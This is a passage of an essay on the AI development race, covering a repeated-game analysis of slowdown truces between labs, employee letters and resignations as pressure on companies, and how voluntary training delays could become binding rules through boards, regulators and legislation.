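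The companies also face this choice repeatedly. Suppose each slows until the other races, and then races for ever. A company that breaks the truce gains 1 point now (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). If it values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, the later losses are worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ). They outweigh the gain when δ is more than one half, so patient companies can keep the truce without a penalty. But each must be able to tell when the other is racing. The truce also fails if an executive believes that the first company to build superintelligence will win everything, because that executive may expect no later rounds.

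thezvi suggested a move of this kind in September. After OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, he wanted Anthropic to hold back its own largest models until about the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. He didn't ask for a public promise, because an agreement between rivals might break competition law. Without one, OpenAI might not know whether Anthropic was returning the favour or was just late.

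The payoffs may be wrong. Anthropic's rising share price suggests that slowing alone might be worth more than 1, at least for a short delay. Amodei describes another advantage, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When a new recruit says he chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, Amodei asks him to tell the companies he turned down, and says they almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. He has an obvious reason to believe this, but competition for scarce researchers could plausibly work that way. It would work best for practices that are easy to adopt, since a rival that copied a damaging delay might lose more than a few recruits are worth.

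The table has only two players, but the real race includes several American companies, as well as Chinese companies that an American penalty wouldn't reach. The table also leaves out the public, who would suffer most of the harm if both companies raced and caused a disaster. An outcome that suits both companies could therefore still be bad.

### Letters and resignations

Staff can make it harder for their own company to race. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company helped the US military analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Within months, Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025, less than seven years later.

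Resignations seem to work best when they expose something specific. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement never to criticise it, although he stood to lose shares worth a large part of his wealth. Journalists then reported the terms of these agreements, and OpenAI dropped them within days. Other departures have produced warnings but no clear change. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, also left that year and said that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI disbanded his team.

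Resigning also removes the person most likely to object next time. If 20 of a company's 100 researchers would refuse to work on an unsafe model and 10 of them resign, the share of objectors falls from 20 per cent to 11 per cent.

The staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* shares its main phrase with Amodei's essays, so it is hard to tell whether employees persuaded their executives or were agreeing with them. Employees also risk much less by signing a letter than by resigning, and an executive can welcome a general call to slow down without changing any plans. The letter would put more pressure on a company if the signatories named a training run they would refuse to work on without outside checks. OpenAI's staff had that kind of power in 2023, because the company could hardly have operated without them, and they used it to bring back a chief executive.

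### When a decision becomes a rule

A personal decision becomes a lasting rule when it would still bind the company after the person who made it left or changed his mind. By that standard, the delays of 2026 are still personal decisions. Amodei can start pretraining in January or wait until March, and nobody outside Anthropic can make him do either. The company also calls its 14-day waiting period an experiment.

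OpenAI has gone a little further by writing down some triggers. After the August pause, it kept its new rules on monitoring and serious alerts, which a new manager would have to change deliberately. In its September guidelines, OpenAI says it is working on a framework to codify its requirements for safety documents. It has since said that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee its judgements about whether safeguards are adequate. Directors who can refuse a manager's request offer more protection than a policy the manager can rewrite, though the directors of 2023 also had great power on paper.

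The rules are much harder to reverse when someone outside the company enforces them. British banks that wanted to loosen the Senior Managers Regime had to persuade two regulators and a government, in public. So far they have won less paperwork, but senior managers remain personally responsible. Congress has repeatedly renewed the Price-Anderson system since 1957, and continued to do so long after its designers had retired.

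An executive who wants to slow down can therefore do more by helping to pass a law than by delaying one model, because the law would also bind his successors and competitors. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, offered Altman something similar in September, when he asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight and said Altman could join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. thezvi reports that OpenAI said it was open to working with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

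That reply makes sense if OpenAI would slow down when its rivals had to, since an order against OpenAI alone would leave them free to race, but it would also suit a company that wanted no order at all. OpenAI could show which is the case by backing a specific bill that gives someone else the power to stop its training.
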